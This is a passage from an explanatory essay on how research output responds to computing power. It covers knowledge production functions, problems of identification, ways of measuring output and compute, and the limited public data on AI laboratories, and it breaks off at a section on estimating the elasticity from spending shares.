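# Estimating how research output responds to computing power from sector-level innovation data

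## What is being estimated and the terms it needs

Much research now depends on computers. Meteorologists simulate the atmosphere, chemists simulate how proteins fold, oil companies use computer models to decide where to drill, and AI companies train and test models. The compute elasticity of research is the percentage by which a field's output of new knowledge rises when its computing power, or compute, rises by 1%. The equations behind it come from the economics of growth, where the usual input was the number of researchers and computers were seldom a separate input.

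Weather forecasting is an example of the evidence an estimate starts from. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared the accuracy of forecasts over time with the compute used to produce them. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a three-day forecast that was a third of a degree more accurate. Extra staff probably doesn't explain the improvement, since the US agency responsible for forecasting shrank from nearly 13,000 employees in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015.

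Converting a third-of-a-degree improvement in forecasts into an elasticity requires choosing a unit of output and specifying its starting level. It is also doubtful whether a better forecast counts as knowledge, since a bigger computer running last year's model predicts the weather better without anyone having learned anything. Thompson and colleagues treated forecasting skill as ordinary output, like a factory's. They did not use the economists' equation for the growth of knowledge because it requires performance per unit of input, and they had measured only performance.

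Research output means the new knowledge that a field produces in a given period. Nobody can count knowledge directly, so researchers pick something measurable that improves as people learn. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) uses the density of transistors on computer chips, the yields of crops, and deaths from cancer and heart disease. Compute means the number of operations computers carry out. Money is a poor substitute because the price of an operation has fallen so fast that a flat budget buys more every year. A sector is a body of research with its own measure of output, together with the people and machines working to improve that measure. Where a sector ends is partly a matter of choice. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of chess programs, where the inputs could be the few people who write the leading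 programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines elasticity in the standard way, as the percentage change in an output that a 1% change in one input causes while the other inputs stay the same. When output is proportional to an input raised to some power, the elasticity is that power. If the power is 0.15, then 1% more compute gives 0.15% more new knowledge per period, twice the compute gives 11% more, and ten times gives 41% more.

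Whether the true elasticity is nearer 0.15 or 0.6 affects how a laboratory should spend another million dollars, since the better choice between chips and salaries depends on how much research each would add. It also affects how much a chip shortage would slow research. A field that lost half its compute would still produce about 90% as much new knowledge per period at an elasticity of 0.15, but only 66% as much at 0.6. The elasticity also matters for how far AI could speed up economic growth, because research that relies on AI appears to depend more on compute than other research does.

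### The knowledge production function

Around 1990 the leading models of growth through research, Paul Romer's among them, assumed that each researcher adds a fixed percentage to the stock of knowledge. With A for the stock of knowledge, L for the number of researchers and θ for a constant, that assumption reads:

new knowledge per period = θ · A · L

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, θ · L. Doubling the number of researchers would therefore double this rate for as long as they stayed at work. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of the industrialised economies contradicts this. In the American data that Bloom and colleagues later compiled, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been roughly stable or has fallen.

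Jones's remedy was to let the existing stock of knowledge count for more or less than proportionally, by putting an exponent on it:

new knowledge per period = θ · A^φ · L

The exponent φ combines two opposite effects of past discoveries. They can make today's researchers more productive, which Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, describes as standing on the shoulders of predecessors. They can also use up the easy finds, which Jones compares to fishing in a pond where each catch makes the next fish harder to catch. The exponent is positive if the first effect is larger, zero if the two cancel, and negative if the second is larger, in which case each researcher finds less as the stock grows. At φ = 1, the equation reduces to the Romer version.

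Oil exploration is the most literal case of depletion. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the compute raised BP's rate of successful drilling by 43 percentage points, but with compute held constant, the rate fell by 14 points a year as the easier wells ran out. On those figures, BP would have to roughly double its compute every year to keep its success rate from falling.

Bloom and colleagues use the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" to mean that a constant number of researchers can no longer sustain a constant percentage rate of growth. This is true whenever φ is below 1, even if it is well above zero. Computer chips are their best-known case. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year from 1971 onwards, but the research effort behind it grew by about 6.8% a year and ended up 18 times as large. If doubling the effort doubles the new knowledge produced at any given moment,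 those two rates put φ at about 0.8. At that value, existing knowledge of chips still helps engineers make further advances, but not enough to hold the growth rate steady without more engineers.

The researcher term L also needs an exponent, b, because twice as many researchers may produce less than twice as much. Some will duplicate each other's work, an effect economists call stepping on toes. If b = 1, duplication causes no loss, and if b = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 41%. Bloom and colleagues report that there is no consensus on the value of b, and mention one economist who considered a value above 1, reasoning that researchers make each other more productive.

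None of this yet includes a computer. Jones left equipment out of the production of ideas to keep the model simple. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, gave it a place by separating what researchers contribute from what compute contributes. With C for compute, the full knowledge production function is:

new knowledge per period = θ · A^φ · C^a · L^b

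The exponent a is the compute elasticity. At a = 0, extra compute adds nothing. At a = 1, doubling compute doubles the new knowledge that the same researchers produce from the same starting point. Values between 0 and 1 mean diminishing returns, so each doubling of compute brings the same percentage gain but takes twice as many additional operations as the one before. The constant θ captures everything else that makes a sector productive, such as the quality of its data and how it organises its work. A higher θ raises output at every level of compute without changing a.

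The value of a is the same whether output means new knowledge or the growth rate of knowledge, because the stock A stays fixed in the comparison and a 1% rise in one is therefore a 1% rise in the other. Multiplying powers together also assumes that compute and researchers can replace each other to a moderate, fixed degree, which may be false.

Notation varies between works. Besiroglu and colleagues write β for a, γ for b and θ for φ. Erdil and colleagues put the growth rate on the left-hand side, write β for 1 − φ and use a single exponent λ for all research inputs together. So a "β of 0.2" can mean a modest effect of compute in one work and a φ of 0.8 in another.

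### Three responses to more compute

The compute elasticity a describes what happens at once, with the same researchers and the same stock of knowledge. It leaves out what the extra discoveries do to later research. For that, it helps to write the equation as a growth rate:

growth rate of knowledge = θ · C^a · L^b / A^(1−φ)

Suppose a sector is growing steadily when its compute jumps to ten times what it would have been, and stays ten times as high. Take a = 0.15, close to the lower of Besiroglu and colleagues' two estimates from pooled computer vision data (0.145 and 0.176), and φ = 0.5, the value they settled on after surveying earlier work. The term C^a rises by a factor of 1.41, so knowledge at first grows 41% faster than before. As the stock A rises above its old path, the denominator grows and the growth rate falls. Growth returns to its old pace when A^0.5 is also 1.41 times what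 it would otherwise have been, which puts A at 1.41 squared, or twice, its level on the old path.

Multiplying compute by some factor eventually multiplies the knowledge level by that factor raised to the power a/(1−φ), which is the long-run compute elasticity. In the example, the elasticity is 0.15/0.5 = 0.30, so ten times the compute eventually gives about twice the knowledge, since 10^0.30 ≈ 2. Jones derived the same expression for researchers, with b in place of a. The elasticity depends heavily on φ, as the table shows for a = 0.15.

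| φ | Long-run compute elasticity | Eventual knowledge level with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.075 | 1.2 times as high |
| 0 | 0.15 | 1.4 times as high |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 2 times as high |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 5.6 times as high |
| 1 | No finite value | No fixed multiple: growth stays 41% faster |

An error in φ can therefore distort a long-run forecast more than an error in a. The eventual gain in the example would be a factor of 2.5 if a were 0.20, and a factor of 5.6 if φ were 0.8.

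The long-run response can also take decades to develop. In a sector whose knowledge grows by 4% a year, the example gives a lead of only about 45% after 35 years. AI software improves much faster. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, triples every year. At that pace, the same lead would take about fifteen months. Ten years of data from a slow sector would therefore mostly show the immediate response, while ten years of AI data would also include much of the long-run response.

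Both of these numbers keep the researchers fixed, and in practice a laboratory that buys chips tends to hire as well. If the number of researchers rises in proportion to compute, new knowledge per period rises by a + b. Besiroglu and colleagues put b at 0.28 to 0.30 in the same pooled data, so the total response is between 0.42 and 0.47, not far off three times the response to compute alone. Ten times the compute would multiply new knowledge per period by 1.4 to 1.5; ten times the compute and ten times the research talent would multiply it by 2.6 to 3. (Their b refers to an index of the researchers' track records, which has no natural unit, so "ten times the talent" is looser than it sounds.)

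Cunningham and colleagues combine the two adjustments. They estimate that the long-run response to all research inputs at once, (a + b)/(1−φ) in this notation, is about 1 for AI. Their estimate is rough and assumes that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort both triple each year. The vision estimates give 0.85 to 0.95 for the same quantity with φ = 0.5. Most of the sevenfold gap between the 0.15 in one work and the 1 in the other arises because the two figures measure different quantities.

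This confusion is most tempting in AI because its inputs have grown together. In the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold each year and the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold. Dividing the growth of AI progress by the growth of compute therefore attributes to compute the progress that came from added staff. Cunningham and colleagues suggest separating the quantities by surveying research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both.

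### Training, experimental and inference compute

So far C has been a single quantity, but in an AI company it covers at least three activities. Training compute is used for the run that produces a released model. Experimental compute is used for earlier research runs, such as small-scale tests of a new design. Inference compute is used to run finished models for customers or the company's own researchers.

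Epoch AI, an industry research group, estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The remaining 90% went to experiments, synthetic data generation and other research. Company accounts can obscure this split. According to press reports that Epoch AI drew on, OpenAI spent $3 billion on "training compute" that year, six times the estimate for final runs, so most of that spending must have gone to something other than final runs.

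In Cunningham and colleagues' model, experimental compute and inference compute help researchers find better algorithms, which is new knowledge. Training compute directly makes the released model more capable, just as the bigger weather computer improves the forecast without any advance in meteorology. They report an elasticity of capability to training compute of about 6.5, with capability measured as the exponential of an index of benchmark results. That figure would change with the scale, and it does not measure how many more algorithmic discoveries a laboratory would make with 1% more experimental compute.

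Even for the same output, a 1% increase in total research compute can mean different percentage increases in its parts. With OpenAI's 2024 split, adding 1% to total research compute would raise final training compute by 10% if all of it went to final training, but would raise the rest by only 1.1% if it went to everything else. An elasticity for total compute therefore holds only for the mix it was estimated from. The effect of a 1% increase in every kind of compute is the sum of the separate elasticities, but if only one kind grows, only its own elasticity applies.

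The mix has also been changing quickly. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a model released that July, reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The company adds that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress. Still, a coding model does work that an employee would otherwise do, so adding this sort of compute is more like hiring than like buying a bigger laboratory. An elasticity estimated from years when people wrote nearly all the code mainly reflects compute used for training and experiments, and it would be a poor guide to the effect of adding a thousand copies of a coding model.

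### Identification and reverse causation

Even with good measures of knowledge, compute and researchers for a sector, it may be impossible to determine the parameter a. Economists call this a failure of identification, which means that the true value of a parameter and some other value would have produced the same observations, no matter how many were collected.

Imagine a sector where, every year, knowledge grows by 10%, compute by 30% and the number of researchers by 5%. For growth to stay steady, the exponents have to satisfy

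(1 − φ) · 10 = a · 30 + b · 5

With φ = 0.5, both a = 0.15, b = 0.1 and a = 0, b = 1 solve this equation. Compute accounts for nearly all of the growth in the first case and none of it in the second, yet the data would be identical. Another fifty years of the same growth would not help tell the two cases apart. It would help to have data from a period when the growth rate of compute changed and that of researchers did not, or from a second sector where the two grew at rates different from those in the first.

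Leaving compute out of the data does not avoid the problem. Erdil and colleagues warn that studies of software progress that count only researchers can miss growth in the compute used for experiments. If the number of researchers and compute have risen together, the estimate of b includes the effect of compute and comes out too high.

Reverse causation is a different problem, and in some ways a worse one, because it produces a definite but wrong estimate. Suppose a laboratory tries ten ideas on a small scale, gives most of its chips to the two that look best, and gets its best results from those two. They succeeded partly because they had more chips and partly because they were better ideas, which is also why they got the chips. A comparison of the ten projects attributes both effects to compute, so the estimate of a is too high. Data on more projects from the same laboratory would only make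 the wrong estimate look more precise. The same can happen between sectors, when a field close to a breakthrough attracts investment in computers. The bias could run the other way if managers sent spare compute to projects that were stuck, but they seem less likely to do this regularly.

An experiment would solve both problems. If a laboratory randomly decided how much compute and how many researchers each team received, the two inputs would vary separately and neither would depend on how promising a team's idea was. Cunningham and colleagues rank this first among the ideal data on how far researchers and compute can replace each other. They also note that it would be expensive, and suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents instead of human researchers.

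## Measuring research output and compute in a sector

Without such an experiment, an estimate of the compute elasticity has to rest on records that people kept for other reasons, such as patent registers, company accounts and the results of chess tournaments. None of them counts knowledge or research compute exactly. That does less damage than one might expect, because an elasticity compares percentage changes. A database that holds only a third of a field's papers every year still grows at the same rate as the field's true output. In general, with growth measured in logarithms,

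growth of the measure = growth of the true quantity + growth of the measure's coverage

Incomplete coverage doesn't affect measured output growth if it stays constant. If it changes over the years, it biases the estimated elasticity, because compute has risen in almost every field over the same period. For example, if knowledge grows by 5% a year and coverage improves by another 5% a year, measured output grows by 10% a year and the estimated elasticity is double its true value. Random errors in the compute figures usually bias the estimate towards zero.

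### Papers, patents and productivity

Paper and patent counts are the easiest measures of research output to get. They exist for nearly every field, go back decades, and give the number of new items per year, which suits the left-hand side of the knowledge production function. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses both to track AI research over about fifty years. The papers come from the artificial intelligence category of a bibliographic database, and the patents from a search for "artificial intelligence" in a patent register. Each count doubled about every ten years.

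Counting documents gives each one the same weight, whether it reports a breakthrough or a small variation on earlier work. If the typical paper now contains less new knowledge than it did in 1980, the count has grown faster than knowledge has. Erdil and colleagues point out that changes in patent law can also alter the number of patent filings without any change in the research behind them. Some economists use patents to measure research effort as well. If a legal change increases filings, effort appears to jump while technology advances at the same rate as before, so the estimated effect of research is too low.

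Universities offer a wider choice of outputs. Smith, Gemmill and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the cyberinfrastructure production function model to R1 institutions*, compared the supercomputing capacity of five American research universities with their papers, papers in leading journals, doctorates and research spending. Research spending is really an input. A university with more research money can buy more computers, so spending and computing capacity would rise together even if the computers did nothing for research. The choice of measure made a large difference at one of the five, where computing capacity had a correlation of 0.90 with research spending and only 0.22 with doctorates.

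Economists often prefer to measure research output by productivity, since it reflects what the research was worth to the people who used it. Total factor productivity is the part of an industry's output left after subtracting the contributions of workers, buildings and machines, so it depends on what the economist subtracts. Erdil and colleagues give the example of adding a separate term to a growth model for workers and capital that are in the wrong firms. Growth from moving them to better firms then no longer counts as knowledge, so the estimated return to research falls even though the research data are unchanged. Assumptions about the value of schooling and the shares of income that go to labour and capital have similar effects.

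Productivity has another drawback for studying compute, because calculating it requires subtracting the contribution of machines, including computers. If statisticians underestimate how fast computer prices fell, they also underestimate how much computing power an industry acquired, and they count the contribution of the missing computing power as productivity growth. The industries that bought the most computers would then show the most spurious productivity growth.

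### Physical performance

In some fields, practitioners already measure performance. Thompson and colleagues used the error in temperature forecasts, the percentage of exploratory wells that found oil, the similarity between predicted and real protein structures on a scale of 0 to 100, and the ratings of chess and Go programs. These measures don't require a price index and often cover long periods. For example, the average error in American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017.

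Turning a score into a quantity of knowledge is harder. In chess, for example, the estimated elasticity depends heavily on the scale used. Elo ratings predict who will win, and a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 242 points. For a program rated 2,000, that is a 12% higher rating, which implies an elasticity of about 0.05. But the same gain multiplies the program's odds against a fixed opponent by four, which implies an elasticity of 0.6.

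Erdil and colleagues suggest measuring output on a scale where steady exponential growth in the inputs eventually produces exponential growth in the output, because the equation suits such a scale. Chess programs used about 38% more compute each year and gained about 38 rating points a year. By this rule, the odds of winning are a better scale than ratings because they grew exponentially. The rule is harder to apply to forecast errors, since each tenfold increase in compute has cut them by about the same amount, and that cannot continue once they are close to zero.

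Even on the right scale, a score mixes knowledge with raw computing power. A weather forecast, for example, can improve because last year's model runs on a bigger computer. To isolate the knowledge, one has to compare different software on the same hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program, running on an ordinary processor from 1994, would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. IBM needed a supercomputer to reach that level a few years later. Erdil and colleagues similarly measured how much less compute newer versions of Stockfish, a free chess program, needed to match older ones between 2013 and 2024. The gains were fairly steady, apart from a jump in 2020 when the developers introduced neural networks.

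This is algorithmic efficiency, and it is probably the best measure of output for any field whose product is software. A weather service could measure it by running its old forecasting models on its current computer. For AI, the published estimates disagree. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates of how fast the efficiency of the whole process of making a model rises, one of 3.5-fold a year and the other of tenfold. In logarithms, the second rate is almost twice the first, so with the same research inputs it would imply nearly twice the long-run response to research. Other researchers found that efficiency in the initial stage of training rose 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Part of the difficulty is that few reliable figures exist for the compute used to make models released since 2024.

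### An index of AI benchmarks

Most measurements of AI progress use benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems with an agreed scoring method. A single benchmark works for only a few years because scores cannot go above 100%, and once models reach that limit, any further progress counts as zero. This happened long ago with MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits. Researchers then move to a harder test, and the old series of scores has no natural continuation.

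Douglas and Verstyuk joined the tests together in much the same way as a stock exchange joins share prices into an index. Their source was Papers With Code, a public database of results, from which they took 8,858 pairs of a task and a dataset, such as translation from English to German on a particular set of sentences. For each day, the calculation has four steps:

1. For every pair with a new record, work out the percentage improvement on the previous record.
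2. Average the improvements, giving more weight to pairs with more results so far.
3. Multiply the average by the number of pairs with a new record, and divide by the number of pairs that entered the database in the past year.
4. Raise the index by the resulting percentage.

Suppose two equally popular tests have new records on the same day, one better by 5% and the other by 10%, in a year when 100 new tests appeared. The average improvement is 7.5%, and multiplying it by 2/100 gives a 0.15% rise in the index. The index has no upper limit because new tests keep entering.

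It doubled roughly every 2.5 to 3 years, as did the separate measures for language modelling, image recognition and chess. Papers and patents had taken ten years over the longer period, although patents also grew at the faster rate from 2012. Total computing power in the United States, by comparison, doubled about every two years. Anyone who simply divided the growth of output by the growth of compute would get 0.2 from papers and between 0.67 and 0.8 from benchmarks. (Douglas and Verstyuk's own elasticity, also 0.20, comes from spending shares and does not depend on this division.)

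There is no strong reason to treat either growth rate as the growth rate of knowledge. The index depends on conventions that could easily have been different, such as whether a test reports accuracy or errors. If a model's accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, the first step of the calculation records an improvement of about 1%. If the test reports the same change as a fall in errors from 2% to 1%, that step records an improvement of 50%. The index also depends on how many tests researchers invent and how many results they submit. Only 1,106 of the 8,858 pairs had ten or more results, so most of the tests attracted little competition. The index does provide a single series that covers the whole field and continues after any one test becomes too easy.

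Paper counts and benchmark scores also measure different kinds of quantity. Papers per year are a flow of new work, like the left-hand side of the knowledge production function. The best score so far is a level, closer to the knowledge stock A, and the corresponding flow is the year's improvement in that score. Douglas and Verstyuk put both papers per year and the best score into the same equation. This makes little difference while everything grows at a constant rate, because a stock and the flow that feeds it then grow equally fast. It would matter if research shrank. A record score never falls, so a year with fewer computers and fewer researchers could fit their equation only if some unexplained productivity had risen, a difficulty they acknowledge.

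### Intermediate and final output

Research passes through several stages before anyone benefits, and a measure from an early stage can rise much faster than one from a late stage. The clearest evidence comes from commercial and open-source programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with one who was similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The tools came in three generations, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone on an assigned task. With all three generations in use, the effects were as follows.

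| Measure of output | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes offered for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. In logarithms, the first change is about four times the second, so using commits instead of releases would multiply any elasticity by about four. With lines of code, the factor would be eleven.

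The gap may be even wider when output is measured by use. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four large app marketplaces and found more new apps from mid-2025, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them; the data could not distinguish between the two explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves, where the trend may differ.

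Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, offer a bottleneck in human review as a reason for the loss between stages. In records from 718 companies, AI agents made coding more productive, but the code took longer to review and a larger share of it needed revision.

An AI laboratory has a similar sequence, from code to experiments to methods that end up in a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The GitHub evidence suggests that lines of code can rise a lot while finished products rise only a little, so the eightfold figure is weak evidence about the pace of discovery. However, early-stage measures respond faster. Code appears within days of a change in compute, while a finished discovery may take years, so a short panel could miss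 it.

### Why dollars mislead

Measuring compute looks easier, since companies know what they pay for it. But spending is price times quantity, so

growth of compute = growth of spending − growth of the price per operation

If the price of an operation halves every two years, a laboratory that spends a constant $10 million a year on compute can buy 32 times as many operations after a decade. A study that measured compute in dollars would find that research had improved with no increase in compute.

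National statisticians try to account for better machines by dividing computing spending by a quality-adjusted price index. Thompson and colleagues prefer to count operations directly, because such indexes draw on general speed tests, which implies that a faster processor is worth the same in every field. Smith and colleagues also counted operations for universities, rather than processors, because 10,000 seven-year-old processor cores may well do less work than 7,000 new ones. Operations also vary somewhat, since weather models generally need more digits of precision than neural networks do. This matters little when measuring growth within one sector, but it makes comparisons of computing levels between sectors doubtful.

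Prices can also rise. Erdil and colleagues warn that when a sector's spending is already large, more spending can push up the prices it pays, so twice the money buys less than twice the research. AI has reached that point for some of its inputs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that the expansion of data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and other components. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times those in the same months of 2025. The company attributed a fall in its third-quarter margin mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute bought at higher prices. Each of those dollars bought fewer operations than a dollar spent under its older contracts, so this part of the increase in spending overstates the increase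 in compute.

### Building a stock of compute

Computers last for several years, which means that a sector's computing power depends on past purchases as well as this year's. Economists add the purchases up and subtract an allowance for machines that have worn out or gone out of use. Douglas and Verstyuk applied this method to operations per second instead of dollars. With K for the stock at the end of a year, I for the computing power bought during it and δ for the yearly rate of depreciation, their formula is:

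K this year = (1 − δ) · K last year + (1 − δ/2) · I

where I is investment in dollars divided by the price of one operation per second. The δ/2 appears because machines bought over the course of a year are, on average, half a year old at its end.

Suppose a sector has 100 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second) and spends $50 million a year on more. Its stock depreciates by 30% a year, with half that rate applied to new purchases in their first year. A petaflop costs $1 million in the first year and 30% less each year after that. In the first year, the sector buys 50 petaflops, so its stock becomes 70 + 42.5 = 112.5. In the second year, the same money buys 71.4 petaflops and the stock grows 24% to 139.5. In the third, it grows 32% to 184, although spending has stayed the same. Douglas and Verstyuk likewise found that nearly all the growth in American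 computing power came from falling prices, with only a modest contribution from higher investment.

The estimate of the computing stock therefore depends mostly on the price series, and theirs has few data points. It comes from a Wikipedia table of the cheapest known hardware at various dates, with the years in between interpolated. An error in how fast that price fell passes almost directly into the growth of the stock. Their depreciation rate is also questionable, because they derived it from national accounts in dollars. Old computers lose value largely because new ones are cheaper, but a four-year-old machine can still perform as many operations per second as when it was new. A rate based on value probably writes off working machines too early. As long as the rate is stable, this affects the size of the stock more than its growth.

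The result measures capacity, but estimating the elasticity requires the compute that researchers used. For weather forecasting, Thompson and colleagues also had only the capacity of the US weather agency's supercomputers. They argued that this was good enough because the agency has to publish forecasts on a fixed schedule, so the time available for each calculation has changed little. Universities have no such schedule. Smith and colleagues cite a survey in which only 41 of 69 academic computing centres measured how much people used their systems. Smith and colleagues' own capacity figures, which came from the centres' internal records, leave out machines that belong to individual laboratories and departments. If researchers moved their work from those machines to the central one, measured compute would rise faster than actual compute.

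### The share that goes to research

A larger problem than any of these is finding out how much of the computing power was used for research. If K is the stock of computing power and s is the share used for research, then research compute is s · K, and its growth rate is the growth rate of the stock plus that of the share. Douglas and Verstyuk assumed a constant share for AI, so research compute would grow at the same rate as the stock, but they also presented evidence against this assumption. The revenue of Nvidia, whose chips power most AI research, was equivalent to 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001, 3% in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

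A stock that doubles every two years grows 64-fold between 2010 and 2022. If the AI share of that stock also grew sixfold, in line with Nvidia's revenue, AI research compute grew 384-fold. With a true elasticity of 0.20 and nothing else changing, new knowledge per year would have risen by a factor of 3.3. An economist who saw that rise but only the 64-fold growth in compute would estimate an elasticity of 0.29.

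Nvidia's revenue is a crude guide, since the company also sells chips for video games, and its AI chips serve customers as well as researchers. Douglas and Verstyuk cite a study that implies a much larger correction. It found that the compute used to train individual milestone models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022, four times the growth rate of the general stock. Some of that growth came from concentrating more compute in single training runs, so the figure probably exaggerates the growth of research compute as a whole. Douglas and Verstyuk report that using this faster growth would improve their equation's fit to the benchmark index but not to the count of papers. They also doubt that the share has a clear definition, because computing research outside AI can contribute to AI.

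An AI company may use the same data centres for experiments, final training and customers' requests. Carollo and colleagues note that laboratories build some of this capacity themselves and buy or lease the rest from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Rented chips belong to the cloud company, so counting computers by owner would assign much of the computing used in AI research to the wrong industry. As fields switch to renting, their computing power would also appear to fall.

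Scientific papers seldom report how much compute was used. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from seven rounds of an international competition in predicting protein structures, and could work out the compute for only five of the systems. For one of these, Google DeepMind's first entry, AlphaFold, they had to assume four times the compute of a smaller system built by other researchers. Five data points are very few for a regression, and the sample may be unrepresentative because teams with unusually large computers have more reason to mention their hardware.

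Thompson and colleagues planned to study four oil exploration companies but ended up with one. They dropped ExxonMobil and Total because they had too few observations, and Chevron because they did not trust its data, in which the success rate often jumped between 0% and 100% from one year to the next. The literature therefore covers sectors that kept good records, typically because a single organisation ran a large computer for a single purpose. In weather forecasting, the share of computing used for research is hardly an issue, because nearly all of the machine's work is forecasting. The elasticity in these sectors may differ from that in fields where thousands of small groups share machines.

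### What laboratories and governments record

AI laboratories have most of the information an economist would want but publish little of it. The table lists what Cunningham and colleagues found available and what they would like the companies to release.

| Quantity | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Estimates of total headcount at leading laboratories | Researchers and engineers counted separately, by seniority |
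| Experimental compute | Estimates of its share of research compute at OpenAI, some Chinese companies and one family of open models | Spending by area of research and by year |
| Inference compute for research | No data | Spending by area of research and by year |
| Training compute of released models | Estimates up to 2024 | Reliable figures since then, including later stages of training |
| Total research spending | Compute spending at several companies | Yearly totals, with a suitable price index |
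| Training data | Very few estimates | Spending on data |

The lack of figures on inference is becoming more serious as AI agents take over research work. OpenAI's hundredfold rise in the share of research compute that goes to coding models could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%. Only the second would greatly change total research effort. The price index is a problem because the price of compute falls quickly while salaries do not. No existing index combines the two in the proportions that an AI laboratory spends on them, so the companies would have to build their own.

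Outsiders estimate companies' spending from whatever information becomes public. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI used press reports that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training its models, and treated all of it as research compute. It inferred another $2.7 billion for serving customers from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, it could use the detailed accounts they published when they listed their shares in January 2026.

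Anthropic has since filed documents for a share sale. They show compute and infrastructure expense of nearly $9 billion for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). This total is much more reliable than earlier press reports, but the headline figure includes both research and serving customers. Estimating the elasticity requires knowing how much went to each over several years.

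Official statistics, by contrast, cover long periods but give very little detail about research. The American series that Douglas and Verstyuk used go back to the start of the computer age, but they record investment in computers only for the whole private economy. Separate tables give pay and value added for about 400 industries, including scientific research and development services. The census gives the number of computer scientists and systems analysts. None of these sources shows how much computing power a particular industry has.

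The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes finer tables of investment by industry and type of equipment, which list computers separately. These could support a panel of industries, but they are in dollars and follow ownership, so they have both the price problem and the rental problem. They also don't distinguish a computer in a research department from one in the payroll office. Smith and colleagues measured output using National Science Foundation surveys, which record universities' research spending and doctorates. They had to ask the universities for their computing capacity, and some could supply only a list of processors from which to calculate it.

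### Where to draw the boundary

Even with complete records, researchers would still have to choose between a narrow and a broad definition of the sector. Erdil and colleagues stress that inputs can grow at very different rates under the two definitions, especially in a young field, where the narrow group starts from almost nothing. In their example of chess, the number of people writing the leading programs might rise from 10 to 100 in a decade, while the number working on game-playing software worldwide rises from 5,000 to 10,000. The narrow group would then have grown 3.3 times as fast in logarithms, so the same improvement in chess would imply a return to research 3.3 times as high with the broad definition as with the narrow one.

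The narrow definition leaves out useful ideas from neighbouring fields, and the broad one includes many people who contribute nothing to chess. Compute has the same problem. Neural networks improved Stockfish in 2020, but the computing power that had made them practical was mostly in other fields. The price of artificial light, for which a long historical series exists, presents a similar difficulty. Cheaper light came from research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things. Bloom and colleagues could not construct a series for all this research and left the case out, along with several others.

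Erdil and colleagues found that choosing whichever measure of research input makes the equation fit best often fails. In many of the cases they examined, no measure fitted significantly better than the assumption that research input has no effect. This poor fit reflects a shortage of information, so researchers have to use judgement to choose the boundary.

Every series should at least cover the same sector. Douglas and Verstyuk's output measures cover AI, but their computer data cover the whole private economy, and their researchers include everyone the census lists as a computer scientist or systems analyst. They point out that this mismatch does no harm if AI's share of both computers and researchers stays constant. Their own figures for Nvidia make a constant share of compute hard to believe. Weather forecasting comes much closer to meeting this standard because the forecasts, the supercomputers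 and many of the staff belong to one agency, although its programmers also draw on science done elsewhere.

A usable panel would cover several sectors for at least a decade, with these series for the same group of people and machines in each:

- **Output:** yearly improvement on a fixed task with the hardware unchanged, and a second measure taken from final use.
- **Research compute:** operations actually used, divided into training, experiments and inference, and excluding service to customers.
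- **Researchers:** headcount or hours, separate from other staff.
- **Spending and prices:** yearly spending on compute and on pay, with the price per operation that the sector paid for owned and rented machines.
- **Dates of large changes:** when new machines came into service or access to old ones ended, since yearly totals can hide a sudden change in compute.

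## Reading the elasticity off spending shares

Nobody has yet assembled a panel like that. A much easier method needs only one year's accounts and no measure of knowledge. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly between computers and people, we can use the split to estimate how much it gains from each.

### Why spending follows the elasticities

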